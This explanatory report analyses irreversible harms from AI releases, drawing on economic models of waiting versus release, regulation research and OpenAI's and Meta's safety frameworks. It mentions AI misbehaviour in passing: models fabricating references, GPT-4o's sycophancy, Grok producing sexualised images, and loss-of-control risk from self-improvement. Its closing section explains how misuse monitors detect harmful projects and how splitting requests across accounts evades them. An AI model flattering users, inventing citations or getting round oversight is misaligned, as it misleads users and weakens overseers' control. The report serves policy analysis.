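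Existing checks miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, get past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints containing untraceable references with the versions journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

A fake can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. One in a paper from December 2023 would have gone unnoticed for more than two years if nobody had spotted it before the *Lancet* audit appeared. Discovery has also led to few corrections. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 papers his team flagged remained uncorrected, so only about 45 had been dealt with.

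Meanwhile, other authors have begun to copy the fakes. Topaz said that other papers had already cited some of the invented references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. An author who cannot find a paper but sees it in two other reference lists may reasonably conclude that the search missed it. Carla reasoned the same way about the seed, and the reasoning fails here for the same reason if the earlier authors didn't check.

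Copying also makes fake references harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. Yet they treat a reference as genuine if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited the same title. A fake that enough authors have copied would therefore pass, and the false evidence for it becomes more convincing the longer it goes unnoticed.

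There is little direct evidence on how often people keep citing an invented reference after a correction. The closest comparison is with retracted papers. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* describes recent reports that language models frequently cite retracted papers. A model trained on the uncorrected version of a paper may likewise keep suggesting its fake reference, unless the model looks the reference up.

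If an editor needed 15 minutes to correct each fake reference, correcting the estimated 146,932 from 2025 would take one person about 19 working years, not counting the time to find them. Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals check references automatically when a paper is submitted, and also screen what they have already published. A developer could catch many of the fakes earlier by having the model look up each reference before giving it to the user.

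## Economic models of decisions that cannot be undone

When a late correction repairs little of the harm, as with fabricated references, a developer's best chance to limit that harm is when deciding whether to release a model. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, starting with decisions about wild land and forests.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody could restore it afterwards and the long-term consequences are uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both papers show that planners who rely on today's average forecast approve too many irreversible projects, because they ignore that they will learn more later. This is true even of planners who don't mind taking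 risks.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer can release a model now or wait for one period. A harmless model earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the model is harmful, in which case the second period brings a total loss of 60 unless the developer withdraws the model first. If withdrawal is impossible, releasing now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6

This is positive, so release looks worthwhile. But suppose outside research will show by the start of the second period whether the model is harmful. A developer who waits gives up the first 10 and then releases the model only if it is harmless, which is worth

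0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is therefore better by 2, although releasing now has a positive expected value.

A developer who worked only with averages would miss this. The model loses an average of 4 in the second period (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60), so the developer would conclude that a model held back now would not be worth releasing later. Waiting would then seem to be worth 0, and releasing now would seem better. The quasi-option value is the difference between what waiting is worth, 8, and what it seems to be worth to someone who ignores the coming research, 0.

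*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) warns against confusing the quasi-option value, 8 in this example, with the net advantage of waiting, which is only 2. In its analysis, the quasi-option value is always positive, but the net advantage can be negative. If the model earned 15 in the first period, releasing now would be worth 11. The quasi-option value would still be 8, but the net advantage of waiting would be negative, so the developer should release at once. Arrow and Fisher also allow that an irreversible action can still be worth taking. They write that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

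Now suppose the developer can withdraw the model, and has a probability d of noticing the harm and doing so in time. The expected harm was 12 (0.2 × 60), and withdrawal prevents a fraction d of it, so releasing now is worth

6 + 12d

This exceeds 8 when d is more than one sixth. The developer can act in time only if the detection latency plus the response latency is shorter than the time before the harm occurs. For an open-weight model, whose copies nobody can recall, d may be close to zero.

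With the same probabilities and payoffs, the answer changes again if only release, not outside research, can reveal the harm. A developer who waits then learns nothing, still faces an average loss of 4 from releasing in the second period, and so never releases the model. Waiting is worth 0, while releasing now is worth at least 6, even if the developer cannot withdraw the model later.

Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent when the evidence can arrive without the project, and dependent when only the project can produce it. An oil company may have to drill off California to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental questions were more like the forest example. Economists now disagree about which kind of learning better describes AI.

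### When time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, analyse an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose quality improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that switched will be unable to go back. Secondary schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

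Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns with time, at a speed that does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely to be on its way. In simplified form, a sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is coming, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The lasting loss is the present value of everything a trapped sector would lose. If every sector could switch back (η = 0), the right-hand side would be zero, and each would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

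In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if it is coming, it is expected to take 20 years to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to switch back to the old one. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The table applies the paper's formula to these numbers.

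| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Best share of sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Best share, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The best adoption path starts slowly and then speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster-growing one. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage if it proves harmful. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little.

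These times depend heavily on the inputs. Both technologies start at the same quality, so switching gains almost nothing in the early years. A new technology that was much better from the start would spread sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that nobody knows the true values well. More generally, they find that firms adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. The ideal tax on a sector's use of the technology is proportional to η, so a sector twice as likely to be trapped should pay twice as much tax, other things being equal. Where such precise taxes are impractical, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

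### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and finds that the new assumption generally favours faster adoption. In a January 2024 version of the analysis, Gans considers two periods and assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of potential users who adopt the technology in the first period. A harm therefore has a 10% chance of being discovered if a tenth of them adopt the technology, and is certain to be discovered if all of them do.

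Suppose full use of a technology earns 10 per period, and a harmful one also does 30 in damage per period from the start. Under Gans's assumptions, with both periods weighted equally, the best level of use in the first period is as follows.

| Chance that it is harmful | No way to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 34% | 0% | 100% | 49% |

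With a 34% chance of harm, the technology loses 0.2 per period on average, so nobody should adopt it if there is nothing to learn. When adoption is reversible, society can accept that small expected loss to learn whether the technology is harmful, because there is a 66% chance that it is harmless and will earn 10 in the second period, an expected gain of 6.6. When adoption is irreversible, early adopters cannot stop if the technology proves harmful, so the best choice is to start with about half of society. Irreversibility also leads the more optimistic planner to cut first-period use from everyone to 58%.

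Gans then replaces learning by use with "lab learning", in which tests can reveal the harm before anyone adopts the technology, so learning is no longer a reason to adopt early. If adoption is reversible, the prospect of test results does not change the first-period decision, because society can act on the results whether or not it has already adopted the technology. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner has reason to wait for accurate results, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

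The two analyses are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about which assumption fits AI. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well when their results carry over to real use, as they often do for drugs and building materials. He is more doubtful about such tests for technologies that change people's behaviour, since a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have broader effects in general use. Acemoglu and Lensman say they treated learning as independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and concede that early adoption might speed up learning, though it might also increase the risk.

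The incidents described earlier support both assumptions. Tests before launch could have revealed that Grok would undress people in images and that GPT-4o was sycophantic. But a small rise in the share of users showing signs of psychosis would appear only once a model was widely used.

### How many users it takes to learn

Even when a harm can be discovered only through use, a little use may be enough. In the first example, suppose the developer can start with a share s of the users, that those users are trapped if the model proves harmful, and that even a small pilot reveals whether the model is harmful. The pilot is then worth 8 − 2s. With 1% of the users it is worth 7.98, almost as much as free outside research and well above the 6 from full release. If the chance of discovery instead equals the share of users, as Gans assumes, the best first step is to release the model to 92% of them,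 which is worth only about 6.08.

For many faults in a very large product, the chance of discovery is not proportional to the number of users. The test for signs of psychosis discussed earlier needed about 600,000 users on the new version, less than 0.1% of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. Exposing most of the remaining users would have added harm without adding much information. Some harms, such as effects on schools or elections, depend on widespread use, and a small pilot could miss them entirely. Others take a long time to appear in each person, so a developer would need a longer pilot, but not necessarily a larger one.

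Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for these differences. In their analysis, the probability of learning about the risks from a test on n users is

(n/κ)^α

up to a maximum of 1. Here κ is the number of users that makes learning certain, and α, which is below 1, determines how quickly the benefit of adding users declines. If κ is one million and α is 0.5, a test on 250,000 people has a 50% chance of producing the information, and a test on 10,000 has a 10% chance. The closer α is to zero, the more a small test reveals.

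They conclude that when the risk is uncertain enough, a regulator should require a limited release and then use the results to approve or withdraw the model. Their main reason for not relying on taxes or damages is that developers may be sincerely more optimistic than the regulator, and the prospect of paying for harm will not deter a company that expects none. Their example of a limited release is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. They also quote Sam Altman's view that the only way to address such risks is to "ship product and learn", which is consistent with either a pilot or a full launch.

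A pilot limits the harm only if the developer can confine the model to the pilot's users. Guerreiro and colleagues find that testing on users loses its value when the whole model cannot be recalled after a first release. The regulator should then allow the release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. Their analysis of this case leaves out the second period, so it does not cover a developer who could wait for outside research.

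### What a silent harm does to these results

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone recognises a disaster when it happens, and Gans assumes that full use always reveals the harm by the second period. Neither assumption fits a harm like Claude's intrusion of January 2026, which nobody at Anthropic noticed until August.

A period without visible problems is also less reassuring when harm can go undetected. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is harmful, and a year passes without any sign of harm. If monitoring would have revealed a harm 90% of the time, the chance falls to 2.4%. If it would have revealed one only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 15%. A developer who widens access after an uneventful pilot therefore needs to know how likely the monitoring was to find a problem. Delay is particularly harmful when use grows quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months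 after its launch, according to Gans, so a fault that took two months to find could have reached that many people.

Immediate release is the better choice only if the probability of noticing the harm and withdrawing the model in time is above a threshold. The table gives this threshold for different sizes of the loss, which was 60 in the first example, with that example's other numbers unchanged.

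| Loss if the model is harmful | Outside research will settle the question | Only release can reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 10% |
| 500 | 90% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 98.2% |

For a moderate loss, the chance of timely withdrawal needed to justify release depends heavily on the source of the evidence. At a loss of 100, a developer who expects outside research should release the model only if that chance is above 50%, while one who can learn only from release needs just 10%. At a loss of 5,000, the two requirements are almost the same. Under either assumption, a developer should not release a model with a one-in-five chance of causing a loss that large unless they are almost certain of stopping it in time.

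The column for outside research assumes the research is always right. If the research finds only some harmful models, waiting is worth less. Provided the research is good enough to make a later release worthwhile, waiting is better at a loss of 500 only if the research would catch a harmful model at least 10 percentage points more often than monitoring would after an immediate release. At a loss of 60, the difference has to be at least 83 points. Extra testing before release is therefore easier to justify for severe harms, even when the testing is only slightly better than monitoring.

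### Approval before sale and withdrawal after it

Release tests and monitoring can also work together, as they do for medicines. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, ask how a regulator should combine them. Before approval, tests cost money but the product harms nobody. After approval, evidence arrives at no direct cost, but a bad product does damage while it stays on sale.

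The best policy sets three thresholds for the regulator's confidence that the product is good. With invented numbers, the regulator might abandon a product below 30% confidence, approve it above 80%, and withdraw it from sale below 45%. The withdrawal threshold is never below the abandonment threshold or above the approval threshold. At 60% confidence, this regulator would keep testing a new product but leave an existing one on sale, because withdrawal is final and the evidence may still improve. At 40%, it would withdraw the existing product but keep testing the new one, since testing does no harm.

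A regulator who follows this policy tolerates more doubt about a product already on sale than about a new one. That is reasonable only if the regulator keeps receiving evidence about the product. If monitoring is poor, the regulator's confidence may stay above 45% because nobody has reported the harm.

In this analysis, an unregulated company would start selling at once and never withdraw the product, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies: making the company pay for harm, letting a regulator order withdrawal, and combining that power with required approval before sale. If a good product would greatly benefit people other than its maker, they recommend lenient approval and no liability, so that companies are willing to pay for the tests. If those wider benefits are small, they find liability useful because it discourages excessive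 experimentation.

They note that practice varies widely between industries. A new drug takes an average of 12 years to go from pre-clinical testing to approval in the United States, while the Boeing 737 MAX went through less than two years of certification tests. They suggest that the threat of liability plays a larger part in aircraft safety.

This analysis is difficult to apply to AI mainly because it assumes that withdrawing a product ends all the harm. When X restricted Grok, people still had copies of the altered pictures, and withdrawing a language model does not remove the references it invented. If harm continues after withdrawal, approving a bad product does more harm, so the regulator should demand more confidence before approving any product.

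Reversing an approval can also be expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities such as company mergers, which are costly to undo and whose effects become clearer only after they begin. They identify when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision. An AI developer planning a business around a model might welcome such a promise, but the promise would prevent the regulator from acting on a harm that took a year to appear.

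### Who has a reason to look for harm

These analyses mostly assume that someone is looking for the harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) ask in *Regulation and responsible innovation* whether that should be the company or the regulator. A company can investigate before launch, but this takes staff and money away from development and makes the product less likely to succeed. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on the market. For efficiency, whichever of the two can investigate more cheaply should do most of the investigating. For digital platforms, Figueroa et al. think this is the company, because regulators find the harms hard to assess.

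Companies may nevertheless prefer not to measure the harm their products cause. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows the product while the harm is unproven, and proving it would only get the company fined. If the expected harm is very large, the efficient policy is to ban the product until someone has measured the harm, and then to impose the highest possible fine. Measuring the harm would lift the ban, but the fine would take all the profit. In both cases, the rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently leave the company with no reason to investigate. Figueroa and colleagues also cite a finding that nearly 90% of AI companies do no research on responsible AI.

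They suggest accepting some inefficiency to give companies a reason to look for harm, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large. Harm would probably be detected sooner, since the company often knows best what its product is doing. However, their main analysis understates the harm from a slow regulator because it assumes that the product does no harm while the regulator investigates. Ofcom's investigation of X was still open after nine months, and Grok continued to produce sexualised images during that time.

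### Choosing decisions that are easy to correct

All of these calculations need a probability of harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody can supply one for a new technology. Genus and Stirling quote his dilemma in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, change has become "costly and slow".

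His example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could have foreseen the effects of leaded petrol or air pollution. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) adds that scientists have known for many decades that petrol cars pollute more than electric ones, yet drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition of such decisions. People must be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and its costs must be small and possible to remove quickly and cheaply. A developer with good monitoring could meet the first condition and still fail the second, as xAI did when users had already saved the altered pictures.

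Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also recommended keeping several technologies available and building systems that still work reasonably well when something goes wrong. He preferred many small units to a few large ones because small units are easier to change or replace. A hospital can more easily stop using a faulty model if it can switch to another supplier's. The protests over GPT-4o showed how hard it is to withdraw a model when people have had 15 months to build their work and habits around a single one.

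Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of the harm. A carmaker in 1908 could not have put a price on monitoring air pollution. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, or the goal might be urgent enough to justify a less flexible approach. Croy would therefore ask only that some of the options under development be easy to correct, rather than every technology.

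The two-period example supports Croy on the budget. Raising the chance of timely withdrawal by one percentage point is worth 0.12 if the possible loss is 60, and 10 if it is 5,000. A developer who cannot tell these cases apart cannot judge whether a monitoring system that costs 1 is worth buying. But Collingridge's advice still helps when two versions of a product cost about the same. For example, if storing a model's changes for a year costs little more than storing them for 30 days, a developer can prefer the year without knowing the probability of harm.

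### Whether irreversible harm needs a rule of its own

Some governments and scholars would give irreversible harm special treatment. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Figueroa and colleagues cite, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which society pays a premium to keep things as they are while it gathers information. He compares this to buying an option, and finds the same idea in American environmental law. Some AI developers also single out irreparable harm in their severity tests.

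The argument for a separate rule is partly practical. Fisher and Hanemann observe that people comparing costs and benefits often replace uncertain quantities with their averages, the mistake that made release look better than waiting in the first example. A rule requiring a pause before an irreversible step would guard against this mistake. Companies also have limited assets, so they may disregard damage beyond what they could pay for. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this strengthens the case for acting before release, because the threat of paying compensation afterwards deters companies too little.

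Past bans show both the benefits and the drawbacks of precaution. Figueroa and colleagues credit the American ban on thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, with preventing severe harm. They also say that regulators banned genetically modified crops and cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, despite limited evidence of harm from other countries.

Delay can also cause permanent losses. If a model would help doctors diagnose a fatal disease earlier, some patients it could have saved will die during a year of further tests. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that delaying a beneficial action often loses significant value and may mean missing the opportunity altogether. A rule that counts only the harm from release would ignore these losses. In the first example, a developer who waits permanently loses the 10 that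 the model would have earned in the first period.

It is also hard to say which harms the rule should cover, since almost every action has some effect that nobody can undo. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, compares reversing an effect to cleaning up flour spilt on a floor. Most of the flour is easy to remove, but the last particle is almost impossible to find, so the chance of complete reversal is a poor measure of reversibility. A rule triggered by any permanent effect would apply to nearly every release. A workable rule would need a threshold for how much serious harm must remain after repair before it applies, and that requires the same estimates as an ordinary calculation.

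The remaining objection is that an ordinary calculation already covers irreversible harm if the analyst includes what people will learn. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis explains how to include quasi-option value in the usual decision rule when a project is uncertain and irreversible and more can be learned about it. Fisher and Hanemann argue that a correct analysis needs no separate term for quasi-option value because its result already includes the value of later information. Adding a precautionary premium would count that value twice.

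Irreversibility does not always call for caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail, for example when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. A developer deciding how many people should have access to a model faces a more complicated problem than one deciding only whether to release or delay it.

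These objections are convincing where analysts can estimate the probability of harm and do include later learning. Where they can't estimate it, or are unlikely to include learning, a pause before an irreversible release is a reasonable default. But a pause is a mistake when no research is coming. In the first example, waiting was worth 8 because research was on its way, and would have been worth nothing otherwise. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what evidence they expect, who will produce it and when, and what result would allow the release.

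## OpenAI's test for severe harm: immediate or beyond repair

At least two AI developers have a rule for harm that nobody can repair. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for handling its models' most dangerous abilities, uses five criteria to decide which abilities to watch most closely. The fifth concerns how fast the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it.

| Criterion | What it requires |
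|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a chain of causes through which advanced AI would lead to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests for abilities that closely track the risk |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 |
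| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it |

An ability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

### Two ways to meet the fifth criterion

A risk meets the fifth criterion if its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Immediate harm leaves no time to detect the problem and step in, and detection doesn't help when the harm has no remedy, even if there is plenty of time. Nagaraj and Lee's formula, which multiplies the chance of timely detection by the chance of remedy, gives a recoverable share of zero in both cases.

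A yes-or-no test can miss risks that are fairly hard both to detect in time and to remedy. Suppose one risk has a 5% chance of timely detection and a 90% chance of remedy after that, so 95.5% of the harm would remain. A second risk has a 30% chance of each, which leaves 91%. An assessor might well call the first risk instantaneous and track it. The second is neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy, so it would not meet the test, although almost as much of its harm would remain.

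The criterion measures the speed of harm from the outcome, such as the release of a pathogen. The model may first give harmful help (the onset) months earlier, while the attacker is still learning laboratory methods. OpenAI can use those months to catch the attacker even if the harm counts as "instantaneous", provided that its monitoring works before the outcome.

OpenAI also seems to use "remediate" broadly, to include containing harm as well as repairing it. The second half of the criterion covers severe harms that are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". A vaccine that arrived two weeks after a release could make many later deaths avoidable, though it could not help anyone who had already died.

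Other developers reason similarly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says some risks get special treatment partly because their effects could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

### What a Tracked Category triggers

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI describes how the harm could come about and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it significantly adds to existing ways of causing severe harm. It has Critical capability if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented way of causing such harm. OpenAI tests models before release, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

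A model with High capability generally needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The requirements vary by category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in self-improvement triggers only security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft and tampering.

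In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It promised to halt further development of any such model until it had worked them out, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 when it found that a model called Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity.

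OpenAI responded by imposing stricter isolation on Astra's training and testing and pausing the work that did not yet meet the new standard, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some work on Astra continued. Whether this honoured the promise to halt depends on whether the new requirements count as the missing safeguards. On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

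Meeting the five criteria can therefore delay a release and lead OpenAI to devote large resources to the risk. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. Risks outside the Tracked Categories have no thresholds that would automatically require such resources.

### Three risks compared

OpenAI has not published a full assessment of each risk against each criterion. The table uses the two criteria that separate these risks most clearly. It splits the third risk, large-scale influence on people, into two forms.

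| Risk | Severe | Immediate | Beyond remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Yes | Partly, because infections take time to spread | Largely |
| AI self-improvement | Indirectly, if people lose control | No | Potentially |
| Manipulated election | Hard to express in deaths or dollars | Yes, once the winner takes office | Often, until the next election |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Possibly, across many users | No | Partly |

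Biological weapons are the clearest case. OpenAI tests whether a model could help at five stages, from the first idea to the release. It warns that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, with "few available societal safeguards". This risk meets the fifth criterion mainly because people could do so little after a release.

Self-improvement is a slower process. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At that rate, a company that reviewed its safety measures every three months would face 15 months of ordinary progress between reviews. OpenAI fears that its oversight would fall behind and that people might lose control of the system. It calls the risk "potentially irremediable" and the acceleration "hard-to-track". So a gradual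 process can meet OpenAI's test if it might become irreversible before anyone notices.

OpenAI did not extend the same reasoning to influence on people. A campaign to manipulate an election may take months, but the result takes effect on a particular day and is difficult to reverse, so the campaign could arguably meet the fifth criterion. It would be more likely to fail the severity criterion, because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage.

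Emotional dependence is more likely to fail on the fifth criterion. It develops over many conversations, and the developer can change the model at any point, so further harm is not inevitable. Its severity is uncertain but could be high. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 imply that about 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody has measured what share of them a chatbot made gravely worse, but if it were 1%, that would be 5,600 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

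### What the 2025 revision removed

Persuasion was a category in OpenAI's framework until April 2025. According to the new version's change log, the company will now handle it outside the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the alternatives: its published rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

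OpenAI explained that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not give slowness as the reason or name the criterion they fail, though its reference to the definition suggests severity. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content.

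OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category, its label for risks that don't yet meet the criteria but deserve further study. It did this with nuclear and radiological risks, which it finds hard to study because much of the necessary information is secret. OpenAI promises to develop better tests for Research Categories and to review the latest findings periodically, a commitment that no longer covers persuasion. Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, a fault that no Tracked Category covered.

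### Meta's version of the test

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which Meta (2025) dates to 3 February, ten weeks before OpenAI's revision, as one influence on the five criteria. The second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It defines the last in nearly the same words as OpenAI.

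Meta acknowledges that this excludes some catastrophic harms, which "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and assigns them to other safety processes. Its list of risks is less strict, because it includes long-running scams in which an AI system wins the trust of many victims and takes their money. The losses build up gradually because the victims lose money at different times. Meta does not explain how such scams meet the fourth criterion, although stolen money can be hard to recover once criminals have laundered it.

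Meta's treatment of loss of control suggests a more systematic way to include slow harms. Meta treats losing the ability to test or monitor a model as the outcome to prevent. It assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow, without trying to predict what a system outside human control would do, or when. The harm may be slow, but the company acts on an earlier step that people might be unable to reverse.

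A developer could do the same for emotional dependence, for example by defining the outcome as the point at which so many people rely on a model that withdrawing it would cause serious harm. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that a model can move towards that point within 15 months.

OpenAI's criterion may not last. In August 2026, the company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and described plans for better monitoring and isolation, but it did not mention the five criteria. It still used the 2025 thresholds when it assessed Astra in September.

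### A wider definition in OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a wider definition of risk. It explains how the company complies with a Californian law on advanced AI and with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

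The new framework covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, even if the harm is neither immediate nor beyond repair. Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the older document's. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference and coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion.

OpenAI's framework still covers some slow harms, but offers weaker protection against them before release. It sets three levels of danger for cyberattacks, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, which OpenAI calls an exploratory area. The company argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand.

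Emotional dependence may still fall outside the framework. OpenAI describes manipulation as strategic, but a chatbot can encourage dependence without anyone intending it. The phrase "single incident" also fits poorly with harm that builds up across separate conversations. If 60 people in 60 cities died over a year after talking to the same model, a regulator would have to decide whether those deaths were one incident or 60.

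The EU Code, which OpenAI wrote this framework partly to satisfy, lists speed and difficulty of reversal among the characteristics of a systemic risk. A fast or permanent harm therefore deserves more attention under the Code, but unlike OpenAI's older framework, the Code does not require every risk to be one or the other. An assessor can also give some weight to a harm that is difficult but not impossible to reverse.

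### Whether slow harms can wait for ordinary monitoring

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the older framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers that meet all five criteria. This matters for slow harms, which can be as large and as permanent as sudden ones. An attack that kills 5,000 people in a day easily meets the criteria. A fault that contributes to 100 deaths a week would pass that total after 50 weeks.

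A slow harm, however, leaves time to respond. If the developer finds and fixes the fault after ten weeks, about 1,000 people will have died, but the developer will have prevented most of the deaths that a year's delay would have caused. No fix would help the victims of the sudden attack. It is therefore reasonable to demand more proof of safety before release when any fix would come too late, as the economic models also suggest.

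But the reply works only if someone is measuring the slow harm. A hundred extra deaths a week, spread across many countries, might not stand out from the deaths that would have happened anyway. OpenAI received puzzling emails from users in March 2025 and announced standard tests for emotional reliance seven months later, in October. At 100 deaths a week, a delay that long would mean about 3,000 deaths.

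A harm may also become harder to reverse while the developer is still gathering evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that could not stop using language models after finding that pupils learned less. An assessor who judged that risk in the first year would think it easy to remedy. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically, which would help if it checked each time how difficult withdrawal had become.

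Leaving slow harms out of the strictest tests is therefore sound only if the developer commits to monitoring them. The developer would have to state which rate it will track for each harm, how often it will measure that rate, and the level at which it will change or withdraw the model. The Preparedness Framework sets no such levels for persuasion or emotional dependence.

### When small-scale misuse gives a warning

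OpenAI partly relies on a similar argument for the fast harms it does track. It runs its most capable models on its own computers, where it can watch how people use them. One argument it accepts for releasing a High model is that monitors will catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". The evidence can cover response time as well as detection, including how quickly human reviewers respond and how long the company takes to block a newly discovered way around the safeguards.

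The argument is strongest when a harmful project takes many conversations. Suppose the monitor has a fixed chance of flagging each conversation, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that it flags at least one before the project is complete.

| Conversations needed | 1% chance of flagging each | 10% chance of flagging each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 500 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

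Even a weak monitor would probably detect a scam operation that needs thousands of conversations. An expert who is missing one step in making a weapon might need only five, so a monitor would have to be very good to catch them. The real chances of detection are likely to be lower than the table suggests, because a monitor that misses one conversation will often miss similar ones for the same reason. A careful user can also spread the work over several accounts so that each request looks harmless.

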